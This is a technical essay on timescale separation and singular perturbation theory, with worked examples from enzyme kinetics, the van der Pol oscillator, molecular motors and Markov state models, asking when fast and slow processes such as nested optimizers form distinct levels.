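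As ε increases, the slow manifold disappears abruptly, but the quasi-steady-state prediction loses accuracy gradually. If x and y both start at 1, then at time 1 the value of y is 0.274 for ε = 0.24 and 0.267 for ε = 0.26, a small change even though the manifold vanishes between those two values of ε. The prediction is 0.368 in both cases, so it was already poor while the manifold existed. For this system, the prediction's relative shortfall e satisfies ε = e(1 − e), so ε must be below 0.09 to keep the shortfall under 10 per cent and below about 0.01 to keep it under 1 per cent.

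A separate slow level could be defined by either of two criteria. The first requires only that a slow manifold exist. This puts the boundary at exactly 0.25, a value determined by the system, but it admits a case in which one process decays only 1.5 times as fast as the other. The second requires the simple prediction to be good, so the boundary depends on how much error one accepts.

The example also shows that ε leaves out part of the coupling's effect. At ε = 0.2, x with y held fixed would settle five times as fast as y would if x followed it perfectly. When both can move, the rates differ by a factor of only 2.6. Comparing how fast two optimizers run separately can therefore overstate the separation between them when they run together.

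### How weak coupling produces slow variables

Near-decomposability is one source of a small ε. *Weak connections, time scales, and aggregation of nonlinear systems* (Peponides and Kokotovic, 1983) extends Simon's results to nonlinear systems. It shows that if weak links join subsystems that each have a continuous range of resting states, the behaviour inside each subsystem is fast compared with the behaviour the links cause. The aggregate model is then the slow part of a singular perturbation problem.

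Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, analyze a building like Simon's, with two floors of two rooms each and no heat loss to the outside. Heat passes easily between rooms on the same floor, while the exchange between floors is multiplied by a small factor ε, which at this point is a coupling strength. They then replace the four room temperatures with the temperature difference within each floor and the difference between the floors' averages. The total heat stays constant, so it needs no equation.

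In the new variables, the differences within floors shrink at a rate that doesn't depend on ε, apart from small corrections. The difference between the averages changes at a rate proportional to ε, so the coupling strength sets the ratio of the two timescales.

This happens because the slow variables are nearly conserved. If ε were zero, each floor would keep its heat and its average temperature would never change. A weak link makes that average change slowly. In the four-state Markov chain, the conserved quantity was each pair's total probability. *Nonexplicit Singular Perturbations and Interconnected Systems* uses conservation laws more generally to find the variables that separate the timescales. *Convergence Rates of Distributed Consensus over Cluster Networks* (2021) treats clusters of communicating devices similarly. Each device repeatedly averages its value with those of its neighbours,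 and the slow variables are the clusters' averages.

Coupling strength and timescale ratio are different quantities. In the example with the threshold at 0.25, x and y influence each other as strongly as x influences itself, and the timescale separation comes entirely from the ε in front of x′. This resembles a fast inner optimizer inside a slow outer one, with strong effects in both directions. In the example with two lines of 100 states, weak coupling did not make the lines settle internally before they exchanged probability. *Time scale modeling of sparse dynamic networks* (Chow and Kokotovic, 1985) therefore uses separate parameters for timescale and weak coupling, and derives bounds in terms of both for when a sparse network has two timescales.

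### How small the coupling has to be

Bousquet and Slotine also give an explicit limit on ε. They use a property called contraction: any two trajectories of a contracting system approach each other exponentially, wherever they start. This is stronger than having a stable resting point, which constrains only what happens nearby. They require the fast variables to contract for any behaviour of the slow ones, and the slow variables to contract once the fast ones have settled. In its simplest form, their remaining condition is

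(ε/β) · (a + bc/γ) < 1

Here the fast variables contract at rate β and the slow variables at rate εγ. The constant a bounds how strongly the fast variables disturb themselves through the weak links, b bounds how strongly the slow variables disturb the fast ones, and c bounds how strongly the fast variables disturb the slow ones. An error in the fast variables can spread to the slow variables and back, and the condition ensures that it is smaller when it returns.

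If the conditions hold, the system ends up within order ε of the simplified prediction and stays there indefinitely, because old errors fade in a contracting system. Tikhonov's theorem covers only a limited time because small errors in y may grow.

For a numerical test, Bousquet and Slotine suppose that an installer has wired an air-conditioning unit backwards between one upstairs room and the room below it, so that it moves heat from the cooler room to the warmer one. The exchange between the other two rooms is normal and twice as strong. If both floors were always at an even temperature, the normal exchange would win and the floors would equalize. For this building they put the critical value of ε at √2/7, or about 0.20. They then simulated it from random starting temperatures:

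- At 0.5 times the critical value, the building behaved as the simplified model predicts.
- At 2.5 times, it had several resting states, which the simplified model does not predict.
- At 5 times, it was often unstable.

None of these runs lies just above the critical value, so they don't show where the prediction first fails. A linear calculation helps to locate one failure. Let p be the upstairs temperature minus the downstairs one for the normal pair of rooms, and q the same difference for the pair with the faulty unit. For small differences, Bousquet and Slotine's equations for the rooms give

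p′ = 1.5(q − p) − 3εp

q′ = 1.5(p − q) + 1.5εq

Both differences die away if 2.25ε − 4.5ε² is positive, which means ε is below 0.5. The even temperature is therefore stable against small disturbances up to about 2.5 times the critical value. The simulation at 2.5 times was just past this point.

A bound of this kind is sufficient but not exact because it assumes the worst case throughout. The heat exchange in the example is nonlinear, and its response to a small change in temperature difference varies threefold. The condition combines the weakest damping with limits on the strongest disturbances, and adds up effects that may partly cancel. Meeting the condition therefore confirms that two levels exist, but a system that violates it may still separate well.

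Bousquet and Slotine expect the critical values to multiply in a system with several levels. If each pair of adjacent levels needed a ratio of 0.2, the slowest of three levels would have to be at least 25 times slower than the fastest.

Singular perturbation theory also corrects Simon's account of what passes between levels. Simon wrote that groups affect one another in the long run only through aggregates. In the theory, each fast variable can affect the slow ones individually through the value it settles to, but how it reached that value drops out. This suits nested optimizers better, since selection can respond to the particular thing an animal ends up learning and not just to an average over everything it learns.

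### Fast variables that never settle

Some fast variables never settle to a resting point and may oscillate forever, even when the slow variables don't change. Averaging handles these cases by replacing the momentary effect of the fast variables with its mean over time.

The basic theorem for oscillations comes from Lev Pontryagin and L. V. Rodygin. It requires that, for each fixed y, the fast problem have a cycle that attracts nearby states exponentially, with a period that stays within fixed limits. Averaging g over the cycle for each y then gives an equation in y alone, whose solution stays within order ε of the true y for times of order 1 on the slow clock. *On Pontryagin-Rodygin's theorem for convergence of solutions of slow and fast systems* (Sari and Yadi, 2004) proves convergence under weaker assumptions about smoothness and about how the cycle attracts. *A coordinate-independent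 Pontryagin-Rodygin theorem for slow-fast averaging* (Rink and Vo, 2025) gives a procedure for computing more accurate averaged equations.

The average must be taken over x's effect on y, which can differ from the effect of the average x. Suppose x = cos(t/ε) and y′ = −2x²y. The mean of x² is one half, so the averaged equation is y′ = −y and y decays at a rate of 1. Substituting the mean of x, which is zero, would instead give a constant y. The exact solution is y(0) times e^(−t − (ε/2) sin(2t/ε)), which differs from the solution of the averaged equation by at most about half a per cent at ε = 0.01.

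A fast process can form a level without reaching equilibrium, provided that its effect has a well-defined average for each value of the slow variables. For example, a learner that never stops adjusting to a regular cycle of seasons might form a level. Bousquet and Slotine note that their analysis extends to fast variables that reach their settled values only on average. *Time scale modeling for consensus in sparse directed networks with time-varying topologies* (2016) uses averaging because the links between devices in its networks change over time. On the slow timescale, these changes become ever faster as ε shrinks, so standard singular perturbation analysis doesn't apply.

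### A network with fast connections

Removing the fast variables can alter the form of the slow equations. Kuehn and Murphy (2026) show this in *Emergent Higher-Order Structure from Fast Adaptive Networks* for oscillators whose connections adapt much faster than the oscillators move through their cycles. In a language model, by contrast, the connections change slowly and the activations quickly.

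Each connection in the model relaxes towards a value that depends on the phases (positions in the cycle) of the two oscillators it joins. With the phases fixed, every connection settles at the same rate. The critical manifold is therefore normally hyperbolic everywhere, and Fenichel's theorem applies. On the critical manifold, each oscillator's speed is a sum of terms, each involving that oscillator and one other.

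The slow manifold differs slightly because each connection lags behind the value it is approaching. The size of the lag depends on the speeds of the two oscillators it joins, which depend in turn on all the oscillators they are connected to. The lag therefore adds terms of order ε that each involve three oscillators. Kuehn and Murphy prove that in a standard model of this type, with one constant nonzero, no sum of two-oscillator terms can reproduce the slow equations when ε is small enough.

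An observer who saw only the oscillators could therefore find three-way interactions that the full system does not have. Omitting these interactions would cause an error of order ε in each oscillator's speed, and over times of order 1/ε on the slow clock, these errors can add up to a large phase difference.

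## Is a large difference in speed enough to separate two levels?

A difference in speed is not enough. Tikhonov's and Fenichel's theorems require a small ε, but they also require a settled state that attracts the fast variables for every value the slow ones take. People often check the speeds and assume that such a state exists. The best-studied case is a reaction in which an enzyme turns one substance into another. Biochemists have been simplifying it since Michaelis and Menten did so in 1913. It has only two variables, so it is fairly easy to see where a speed difference is enough.

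### The Michaelis–Menten reaction

A molecule of the starting substance, or substrate (S), binds to an enzyme (E) and forms a complex (C). The complex either falls apart again or releases the enzyme together with a product (P):

S + E ⇌ C → E + P

Binding has the rate constant k₁, unbinding k₋₁, and product formation k₂. If s and c are the concentrations of substrate and complex, and e₀ is the total concentration of enzyme, then

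s′ = −k₁(e₀ − c)s + k₋₁c

c′ = k₁(e₀ − c)s − (k₋₁ + k₂)c

The usual simplification treats c as fast and s as slow. Setting c′ to zero gives c = e₀s/(K_M + s), where K_M = (k₋₁ + k₂)/k₁ is the substrate concentration at which half the enzyme is occupied. Putting this value of c into the first equation gives the Michaelis–Menten equation:

s′ = −k₂e₀s/(K_M + s)

This is a quasi-steady-state reduction. It works well when there is little enzyme, but biochemists have disagreed about what "little" should be measured against. Eilertsen, Schnell and Walcher (2022), in *Natural parameter conditions for singular perturbations of chemical and biochemical reaction networks*, compare three proposals, in which s₀ is the initial substrate concentration:

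| Proposed by | Small parameter |
|---|---|
| Briggs and Haldane | e₀/s₀ |
| Reich and Selkov | e₀/K_M |
| Segel and Slemrod | e₀/(K_M + s₀) |

### Small parameters and the limits behind them

All three parameters go to zero as e₀ does, and in that limit the true solution converges to the solution of the reduced equation. However, each parameter can also go to zero without this convergence.

Suppose that e₀ equals K_M and the reaction starts with 99 times as much substrate as enzyme. Briggs and Haldane's parameter and Segel and Slemrod's are then both about 0.01. At first the complex settles very quickly and the reduction works. But once most of the substrate has gone, the complex no longer settles much faster than the substrate declines. If k₋₁ = k₂, the two relaxation rates near the end differ by a factor of only 5.8, and the Michaelis–Menten equation makes the final decline 71 per cent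 too fast. The error affects only the last few per cent of the substrate, but starting with more substrate doesn't correct the final rate. In *The Michaelis–Menten Reaction at Low Substrate Concentrations*, Eilertsen, Schnell and Walcher (2024) found combinations of parameters for which no one-variable equation is accurate when substrate is scarce.

Reich and Selkov's parameter equals 1 in this example, which correctly indicates that the reduction may be inaccurate. Eilertsen and colleagues consider it the most suitable of the three parameters, but it can also be misleading. As k₋₁ grows without limit, the parameter goes to zero even though the reduction does not converge.

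The equation can also be wrong when the speeds are well separated. If k₁, k₋₁ and e₀ are all 1 and k₂ is 0.01, binding and unbinding are fast and product forms slowly. When little substrate is left, the two relaxation rates differ by a factor of about 400, yet the Michaelis–Menten equation makes the substrate decline twice as fast as it really does. About half the remaining substrate is bound in complexes, which release some of it as the free substrate falls. As with the slime mould receptor, the slow variable is the total of free and bound substrate, s + c.

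Segel and Slemrod had proposed that the standard equation would still hold in this regime, after an initial settling period, because the timescales are far apart. Eilertsen and Schnell (2019), in *The Quasi-Steady-State Approximations revisited*, show that it does not. With K_S = k₋₁/k₁, the correct equation is

s′ = −k₂e₀s(s + K_S)/(K_S e₀ + (s + K_S)²)

They conclude that timescale separation is necessary but not sufficient for the standard reduction. The example does have a slow manifold, and therefore a slow level. The error came from assuming that s changes only when product forms.

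One way to avoid such mistakes is to begin with the limit instead of the ratio. A Tikhonov–Fenichel parameter value is a complete set of values for the system's constants at which the resting states, normally isolated points, form an attracting, normally hyperbolic critical manifold. Starting from such a set of values, one changes the constants along a stated path, and ε measures the distance travelled. Fenichel's theorem then applies when ε is small enough. The enzyme reaction has several starting points of this kind:

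| Constant set to zero | Curve of resting states | Reduced equation nearby |
|---|---|---|
| e₀ | c = 0 | Michaelis–Menten |
| k₁ | c = 0 | s′ = −k₂e₀s/K_M |
| k₂ | c = e₀s/(K_S + s) | The corrected equation above |

Eilertsen and colleagues derive a new parameter for low enzyme concentrations, k₁k₂e₀/(k₋₁ + k₂)², which is a sharp upper estimate of the ratio between the slow and fast eigenvalues. But it goes to zero in all three rows of the table, so even a good estimate of the speed ratio isn't enough to determine which equation is correct.

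The path can also determine which theorem one needs. In *Hunting ε*, Eilertsen, Tyczynska and Schnell (2021) studied a related reaction in which an enzyme activates more copies of itself. Fenichel's theorem justifies the standard reduction of that reaction in one limit, but another limit requires centre manifold theory, which covers cases where Fenichel's conditions fail.

### Correct averages with the wrong spread

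In a living cell, new substrate keeps arriving. If it arrives at a constant rate k₀, the reduced equation becomes s′ = k₀ − k₂e₀s/(K_M + s), which is still accurate for concentrations if e₀/K_M is small. But cells often contain few molecules of a given kind, and their numbers fluctuate. Modellers commonly account for these fluctuations by treating the reduced equation's conversion rate as the probability per unit time that one molecule of substrate turns into product.

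Thomas, Straube and Grima (2011), in *Limitations of the stochastic quasi-steady-state approximation in open biochemical reaction networks*, compared the variance of the substrate concentration in this reduced model with the variance in the full one. They found that the reduced model overestimates it, relative to the true variance, by

α(1 − α)β / (1 + β[1 − α(1 − α)])

Here α = k₀/(k₂e₀) is the inflow as a fraction of the fastest possible conversion, which also equals the fraction of enzyme occupied in the steady state. β = k₂/k₋₁ compares how often a complex forms product with how often it falls apart. The error is largest when half the enzyme is occupied, so that α = 1/2:

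| β | Overestimate of the variance at α = 1/2 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 33% |

The speed ratio does not appear in the formula, because Thomas and colleagues derived it for the limit in which the complex settles infinitely faster than the substrate. Increasing the separation therefore can't reduce the error. Large values of β also occur in real enzymes. Thomas and colleagues give β as 1 for the digestive enzyme chymotrypsin, 2.8 for lactate dehydrogenase and about 10 for a highly efficient enzyme such as β-lactamase. Strictly, the formula applies to large numbers of molecules, but in their simulations with β = 10 the error stayed near 30 per cent with 1 to 100 enzyme molecules.

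In *On the validity of the stochastic quasi-steady-state approximation*, Eilertsen and Schnell (2021) repeated the comparison with ten enzyme molecules. They held e₀/K_M at 0.01 and α at 1/2 while varying β from 0.01 to 100. The reduced model gave accurate standard deviations only when β was small.

The largest error occurs at α = 1/2 when β is very large. A very large β means that every binding leads to product, so each conversion consists of a wait for binding followed by a wait for product formation. At α = 1/2 the two waits are equally long on average, so their sum has half the variance of a single random wait with the same mean, and product leaves more regularly than in the reduced model. If the inflow contributes one unit of noise, the real outflow contributes half a unit and the modelled outflow a whole one. The reduced model's variance is then 2/1.5 of the true value, which is one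 third too high. When β is small, a complex usually falls apart many times before it forms product, so the total wait behaves like a single random one.

In other systems the error can be much larger and in the opposite direction. Cells make proteins from short-lived messenger RNA, and a reduced model can treat the RNA as a fast variable that stays at its average. Each RNA molecule produces a burst of protein, and the reduced model leaves out these bursts, so it underestimates the variance of the protein number. According to the formulas in *The relationship between stochastic and deterministic quasi-steady state approximations*, the true variance in the limit of perfect timescale separation is 1 + b times the reduced model's, where b is the average number of proteins made from one RNA molecule. If b is 10, the reduced model predicts one eleventh of the true variance.

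One can correct errors of this kind without modelling the fast variables in full. *The slow-scale linear noise approximation* (Thomas, Straube and Grima, 2012) gives a reduced description that is accurate under timescale separation because it derives the slow variables' noise from the full set of reactions. A slow level can therefore have its own equations for fluctuations as well as averages, but one can't get the equations for fluctuations by adding randomness to the equation for the averages. Similarly, a model of evolution that replaces learning with what the average animal ends up knowing might predict the average trait correctly but misjudge how much the trait varies by chance.

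### Timescale separation without a singular perturbation

The reduced model works well for the closed reaction, but adding an inflow causes trouble. Eilertsen and Schnell suggest that this is because the two reductions have different mathematical grounds. If e₀ is zero in the closed reaction, any amount of substrate can remain unchanged with no complex present. These states form the critical manifold that Fenichel's theorem needs. With a steady inflow, setting e₀ to zero leaves substrate accumulating forever, so there are no resting states. The critical manifold appears only if the inflow goes to zero as well. A small e₀ alone separates the timescales but does not produce a singular perturbation, and Eilertsen and Schnell call it a misconception that timescale separation implies one.

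The reduced equation for concentrations is still accurate because of another property, near invariance. If e₀ is zero, the line c = 0 is invariant, meaning that a trajectory starting with no complex stays free of it, even though its substrate keeps increasing. For a small positive e₀, trajectories almost stay on the curve c = e₀s/(K_M + s), so solutions of the reduced equation almost satisfy the full system.

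Eilertsen and Schnell observe that the variance formula amounts to an extra limit on the inflow k₀, which must be far below the larger of k₂e₀ and k₋₁e₀ unless nearly all the enzyme is occupied. Together with a small e₀, this limit puts the system near a Tikhonov–Fenichel parameter value. They speculate that a true singular perturbation gives better conditions for the stochastic model than near invariance does.

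This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose we reduce the inflow in step with the enzyme, so that α stays at 1/2. As both go to zero, the critical manifold exists and Fenichel's theorem justifies the equation for concentrations, as Eilertsen and Schnell note. But α and β haven't changed, so at β = 100 the variance is still 33 per cent too high. Eilertsen and Schnell cite counterexamples and say that a singular perturbation does not guarantee a valid stochastic reduction. The argument about two successive waits explains the error more directly.

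### When the settled state disappears

So far the fast variable has always had a settled state to follow. In the van der Pol oscillator, originally a model of an electrical circuit, it repeatedly loses one. A standard form is

εx′ = y + x − x³/3

y′ = −x

The critical manifold is the S-shaped curve y = x³/3 − x. With y held fixed, a small disturbance in x from this curve grows at the exponential rate (1 − x²)/ε. The two outer branches, where x is above 1 or below −1, therefore attract nearby states, while the middle branch repels them. The rate is zero at the folds, x = 1 and x = −1, where an attracting branch meets the repelling one and normal hyperbolicity fails.

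Suppose the state starts on the right-hand branch at x = 2. As y falls, x follows it down to x = 1, where y = −2/3. Once y falls below that, no resting value of x remains nearby, so x jumps to the left-hand branch at x = −2. Then y rises until x reaches −1, and x jumps back to 2. In the limit of small ε, the whole cycle takes 3 − 2 ln 2 (about 1.6) units of slow time, and the jumps take almost none of it.

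A smaller ε makes the jumps quicker but does not prevent them. The separation in speed also breaks down shortly before each jump. With ε = 0.01, the relaxation time of x is about 0.003 when x = 2. By x = 1.1 it has grown to 0.048, about five times as long as y needs to reach the fold. Jardón-Kojakhmetov and Kuehn report that y overshoots the fold by an amount of order ε^(2/3), whereas the error along an ordinary stretch of slow manifold is of order ε. Trajectories that were close together before the fold still jump together, so the jump is predictable. In certain finely tuned systems, a trajectory can follow the repelling branch for a substantial time before it leaves.

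Someone who saw only y would have a more basic problem, because the present value of y doesn't determine its future. When y = 0, x may be near √3, with y falling, or near −√3, with y rising at the same speed. Predicting y therefore also requires knowing which branch x is on. This means y lacks closure, a property that could serve as a criterion for levels in place of speed.

In the van der Pol oscillator, x does gradient descent on the loss L = x⁴/12 − x²/2 − xy, which has two minima when y is between −2/3 and 2/3. Changing y tilts the loss until the minimum that x occupies disappears, and x then moves quickly to the other one. An inner optimizer, however fast, could likewise follow slow changes in its conditions for a long time and then move abruptly to a very different solution.

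The enzyme reaction has a similar weak point. If k₋₁ and k₂ are zero and there is more substrate than enzyme, the resting states lie on two lines, one where all the enzyme is occupied and one where there is no free substrate. Eilertsen and Schnell show that normal hyperbolicity fails where these lines cross, and that the lines exchange stability there.

### A motor with a speed ratio of 140

A reduced model can lose something important even when the timescales are clearly separated and the settled state is stable. *Violation of Local Detailed Balance Despite a Clear Time-Scale Separation* (Hartich and Godec, 2021) gives an example based on F₁-ATPase, a rotating molecular motor powered by ATP, the cell's fuel. The motor turns 90 degrees when ATP binds and another 30 degrees when it releases the spent fuel, so a full turn takes six steps between six positions.

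Hartich and Godec merge the six positions into three pairs so that the fast step takes place within a pair. If each pair settles internally before the motor leaves it, the logarithm of the ratio of the forward rate to the backward rate should equal the energy that one ATP molecule supplies, in units of thermal energy. With this relation, called local detailed balance, one can calculate how much energy the motor dissipates.

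Under conditions like those in a cell, each ATP supplies about 20 units and the hidden step is about 140 times as fast as the visible one. The merged model gives exactly the right average speed, but only about half the dissipation. Occasionally the motor steps into a new pair and steps back before the new pair has settled. The merged model treats these returns as ordinary backward steps, which makes its backward rate about 22,000 times too high. Backward steps are still so rare, about one for every 22,000 forward steps, that they hardly affect the motor's speed, but they do affect the dissipation, which depends on the ratio of the forward and backward rates.

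A larger speed ratio helps little. At 40 units per ATP, which Hartich and Godec call unphysical, the hidden step in their model is about 70 billion times as fast as the visible one, yet a quarter of the dissipation is still missing. They find that the separation needed for local detailed balance may grow exponentially with the force driving the system.

Their remedy is to define the coarse states differently, using a method called milestoning. They pick three of the six positions as markers and record which one the motor visited last, so a brief step away from a marker and back doesn't count as a change of state. This recovers the full dissipation, even at intermediate fuel levels where the timescales are not well separated. The speeds are the same in both descriptions, so in this case the choice of coarse states matters more than the speed ratio.

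### What has to accompany a difference in speed

For a speed difference to give a usable slow level, at least four other conditions have to hold:

1. The slow variables must be quantities that the fast process leaves nearly unchanged. In the enzyme reaction with slow product formation, this means the total substrate and not the free substrate.
2. The fast variables must have a settled state, or a settled average, that attracts them from where they start and continues to do so over the whole range the slow variables cover. A speed ratio measured at one point is not evidence about the rest of the range.
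3. If there are several settled states, the description must include which one the system is in.
4. The prediction must concern something that survives the reduction. Averages often do, while fluctuations and dissipation may need a different reduced model or different coarse states.

In *Top-Level Operational Equilibrium*, Casamayor Pujol, Rouska and Sedlak (2026) give a similar list for computer systems. They set three requirements for an operator to predict how a network of services will respond to a small adjustment by watching only an aggregate, such as the total number of jobs in progress. First, timescales must be separated and operating conditions must be stable. Second, the aggregate must capture everything about the system's state that the adjustment affects. Third, the aggregate's behaviour must look statistically the same when played backwards.

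They tested a service whose automatic controller adds and removes servers with hysteresis, meaning the controller's response depends on its past as well as the current load. No aggregate met the last two requirements at any controller speed they computed. Predictions from the total number of jobs were wrong by at least 41 per cent of the true long-run response.

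## Does the mathematics fix how many levels there are and where they divide?

The theorems described so far start from a division someone has already made by deciding which links are weak or which variables are fast. To pass the first two of the four tests, the criterion must produce a definite division from the system itself, whatever variables and units we use.

Simon conceded that the number of nearly decomposable systems depends on how close an approximation we require. In his chemical example, covalent bonds have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds about 10. If we ignore every bond weaker than a cut-off just below the covalent range, matter separates into molecules.

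In a substance with only these two kinds of bond, any cut-off between 10 and 80 gives the same molecules. Ionic bonds generally have energies in between, so if a substance has all three kinds, cut-offs of 20 and 70 may divide it differently. The division is definite only if the cut-off falls in a wide range containing no bond energies.

### Looking for a gap

In a list of relaxation rates or times, a wide empty interval is a spectral gap. Researchers who simulate proteins use such gaps to condense the recorded motion of thousands of atoms into a few long-lived shapes and the probabilities of moving between them. The result is a Markov state model. The usual procedure, as Olsson (2021) describes it in *Markov State Models of protein-protein encounters*, runs as follows:

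1. Choose features of the molecule to follow, such as distances and angles between atoms, and usually reduce them to a few combinations.
2. Sort the recorded shapes into many small states, often hundreds.
3. Choose a lag time τ and count how often the molecule goes from each state to each other state in that time. The counts give estimates of the transition probabilities.
4. Compute the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix and convert them to relaxation times, −τ/ln λ. The lag time should be as short as possible, but long enough that lengthening it no longer changes these times.
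5. Sort the relaxation times and look for a gap. If n of them lie above the gap, merge the small states into n + 1 large ones.

One gap in the relaxation times separates two levels. The slower level has one more group, or large state, than there are relaxation times above the gap, as in the Simon–Ando theorem.

For the small protein chignolin, *Machine Learning of coarse-grained Molecular Dynamics Force Fields* (2018) started with 350 small states and found a gap after the third relaxation time, which suggested four large states. The number of slow relaxation times can differ between similar molecules. *Determining Sequence-Dependent DNA Oligonucleotide Hybridization and Dehybridization Mechanisms* applied the same procedure and lag time to four DNA sequences and found five, four, two and one.

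A clear gap between relaxation times doesn't guarantee a good model. *Markov State Models Reveal a Two-Step Mechanism of miRNA Loading* reports such a gap after the sixth relaxation time for Argonaute, a human protein that binds small RNA molecules. The resulting seven-state model still predicted faster changes than the simulations showed, so the researchers used it only for visualization.

### Two lists of relaxation times

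Consider two systems with these relaxation times:

- 1, 2, 1,000 and 2,000
- 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16

The first list has an obvious cut between 2 and 1,000, which differ by a factor of 500. In the second, all neighbours differ by a factor of 2, so any reason for cutting at one point applies equally at the others.

One can still define the gap so that it always returns an answer. *Spectral Map for Slow Collective Variables, Markovian Dynamics, and Transition State Ensembles* (2024) uses the largest difference between neighbouring eigenvalues. But eigenvalues depend on the lag time, since λ = e^(−τ/t) for a relaxation time t. Leaving aside the eigenvalue 1, the largest difference falls in these places:

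| Lag time | Cut in the first list | Cut in the second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | between 2 and 1,000 | between 1 and 2 |
| 3 | between 2 and 1,000 | between 2 and 4 |
| 6 | between 2 and 1,000 | between 4 and 8 |
| 12 | between 2 and 1,000 | between 8 and 16 |

In the second list, the cut simply follows the lag time that the observer chose.

Real systems can lie between these extremes. *Log-periodic oscillations as real-time signatures of hierarchical dynamics in proteins* (2023) gives the two most important relaxation times of one molecule as 73.9 nanoseconds, for a complete change of shape, and 2.7 nanoseconds, for moves between its central and outer states. The ratio between them is 27.

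The ratio between the slowest and fastest times in a list can be misleading. In the second list it is 16, although no two neighbouring times differ by more than a factor of 2. Eilertsen and colleagues point out that the slow timescale should be compared with the slowest of the fast ones. This matters for nested optimizers because each usually has many relaxation times. If an animal learns most things within minutes but one skill over years, the time for that skill determines whether learning as a whole is faster than selection.

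Without a gap between timescales, merging states can give wrong predictions even from perfect data. In *Markov state models revisited*, Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman (2026) analyze a walker on a line of eight positions. At each step it is equally likely to move left, move right or stay, except that it also stays when a move would take it off the end. The longest relaxation times are about 19, 4.6, 1.9 and 0.9 steps, with no clear break. Merging neighbouring positions into four pairs gives the correct long-run probabilities. But their matrices imply that a walker starting at the second position takes 60 steps on average to reach the last pair, while the merged model gives 36.

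The lag time should ideally be much longer than a molecule takes to settle within a state and much shorter than it takes to leave. Aristoff and colleagues warn that there may be no single lag time that meets both requirements for every state. They therefore estimate one matrix for equilibrium and another for one-way journeys. This gives correct answers to particular questions even without a gap between the two timescales.

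### Changes of variables and clock

Near an equilibrium, relaxation rates largely pass the second test. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of the rates of change with respect to the variables, taken at the equilibrium. A smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse replaces A by SAS⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Here S contains the derivatives of the new variables with respect to the old. Counting time in generations instead of seconds multiplies every eigenvalue by the same number, so their ratios stay the same.

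The ratios at an equilibrium stay the same even if the clock's speed depends on the state, as it would if generations shortened as a population evolved. According to *An intrinsic characterization of the Bogdanov-Takens normal-form coefficients* (2026), such a change multiplies the whole matrix at the equilibrium by one factor. But both processes must use the same clock. If we count learning in lessons and evolution in generations, the ratio depends on how many lessons fit into a generation.

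The changes of variables must be smooth, because a merely continuous change can alter decay rates. If y′ = −3y, the cube root of y decays at a rate of 1, so a variable that decayed three times as fast as its neighbour now decays at the same rate. *On local linearization of control systems* explains that if changes of variables need only be continuous, only the number of unstable directions is preserved near a typical equilibrium. A stable equilibrium has none, so no information about speed would remain. Requiring smoothness seems a mild restriction, since the cube root has an infinite slope at zero and would be an odd way to measure a small disturbance.

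Away from equilibrium, the invariance fails even in a simple system. Suppose that u′ = −u and v′ = −10v, so that the local rates differ by a factor of 10 everywhere. We can rewrite the system in two ways:

- Replace u by w = u + u². At the point where u = 1 and v = 0, the local rates are 5/3 and 10, a ratio of 6.
- Keep u and v, but let the clock run so that both rates of change are multiplied by 1 + u. At the same point, the local rates are 3 and 20, a ratio of about 6.7.

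At the equilibrium, both versions still give a ratio of 10. This is why Eilertsen and colleagues call timescale an ambiguous notion for nonlinear systems and compute eigenvalues only near resting states. Rates averaged over a long time are safer, because on a bounded region a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and the effect of that factor on the average rate shrinks as the time gets longer.

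A change of units can also make an ordinary system appear to have two timescales if the new units contain the small parameter. Lax and Walcher (2018), in *Singular perturbations and scaling*, show that such a rescaling is legitimate only under certain consistency conditions. A singular perturbation requires further conditions, including one on the starting values.

### Finding fast and slow directions

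The variables in a model may each be partly fast and partly slow. Suppose a molecule switches between forms A and B at a rate of 1 in each direction, while A alone breaks down at a rate of ε = 0.01. With a and b for the two amounts,

a′ = −(a − b) − εa

b′ = (a − b)

As with the slime mould receptor, the slow variable is the sum of the two amounts. One could rewrite the equations in terms of a + b and a − b, but in most nonlinear systems a suitable change of variables is hard to find. *Quasi-steady state and singular perturbation reduction for reaction networks with non-interacting species* (2019) says that even where such a change exists, it is generally impossible to compute explicitly.

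Coordinate-free theory keeps the original variables and looks for directions instead. Lizarraga and Wechselberger write the system as

z′ = N(z)f(z) + εG(z, ε)

The columns of N give the fast directions on the critical manifold, where f = 0. If Df is the matrix of derivatives of f, the matrix

Π = I − N(Df N)⁻¹Df

removes the fast part of any motion and leaves the part along the critical manifold. In the example, f is a − b and N is the column (−1, 1), so switching moves the state along the direction in which a falls as much as b rises. The slow process alone would reduce a by εa and leave b unchanged. Applying Π divides this loss equally, because switching keeps replacing A from B. The total therefore decays at a rate of ε/2 = 0.005. The exact rate is about 0.00499.

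Computational singular perturbation, which Lam and Goussis developed for chemical reactions, finds such directions by repeated correction. Zagaris, Kaper and Kaper, in *Fast and Slow Dynamics for the Computational Singular Perturbation Method*, describe it for a system x′ = g(x). At each state, one expresses the velocity g in a set of directions A, which may turn from one state to the next. If B is the inverse of A, the components of the velocity are f = Bg, and they change according to

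f′ = Λf, with Λ = B(Dg)A − B(dA/dt)

Here Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g. The last term accounts for how the directions turn as the system moves. It is zero at equilibrium but generally not elsewhere, which is another reason eigenvalues away from equilibrium depend on how the system is described.

The method starts with a guess at the fast and slow directions and computes Λ. It uses any entries of Λ that mix the fast and slow components to correct the directions, then repeats the calculation. The states where the fast components of the velocity are zero approximate the slow manifold. Zagaris and colleagues proved that each round improves the approximations of both the slow manifold and the fast directions by one order in ε.

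In the earlier example, εx′ = y − x, y′ = −x, successive corrections approach the slow manifold quickly. The manifold is a line x = hy, and at ε = 0.1 its exact slope is h = 1.1270. The initial guess, which takes x as the fast direction, gives h = 1. One correction gives h = 1/(1 − ε), or 1.1111, and a second gives h = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), or 1.1250.

The exact dividing line between levels doesn't depend on the choice of variables, but approximations to a slow manifold can. In *Covariant geometric characterization of slow invariant manifolds*, Lebiedz (2017) noted that most practical numerical methods give at least slightly different results in different coordinates. He conjectured a definition based on curvature that would avoid this, but had worked it out completely for only one test model.

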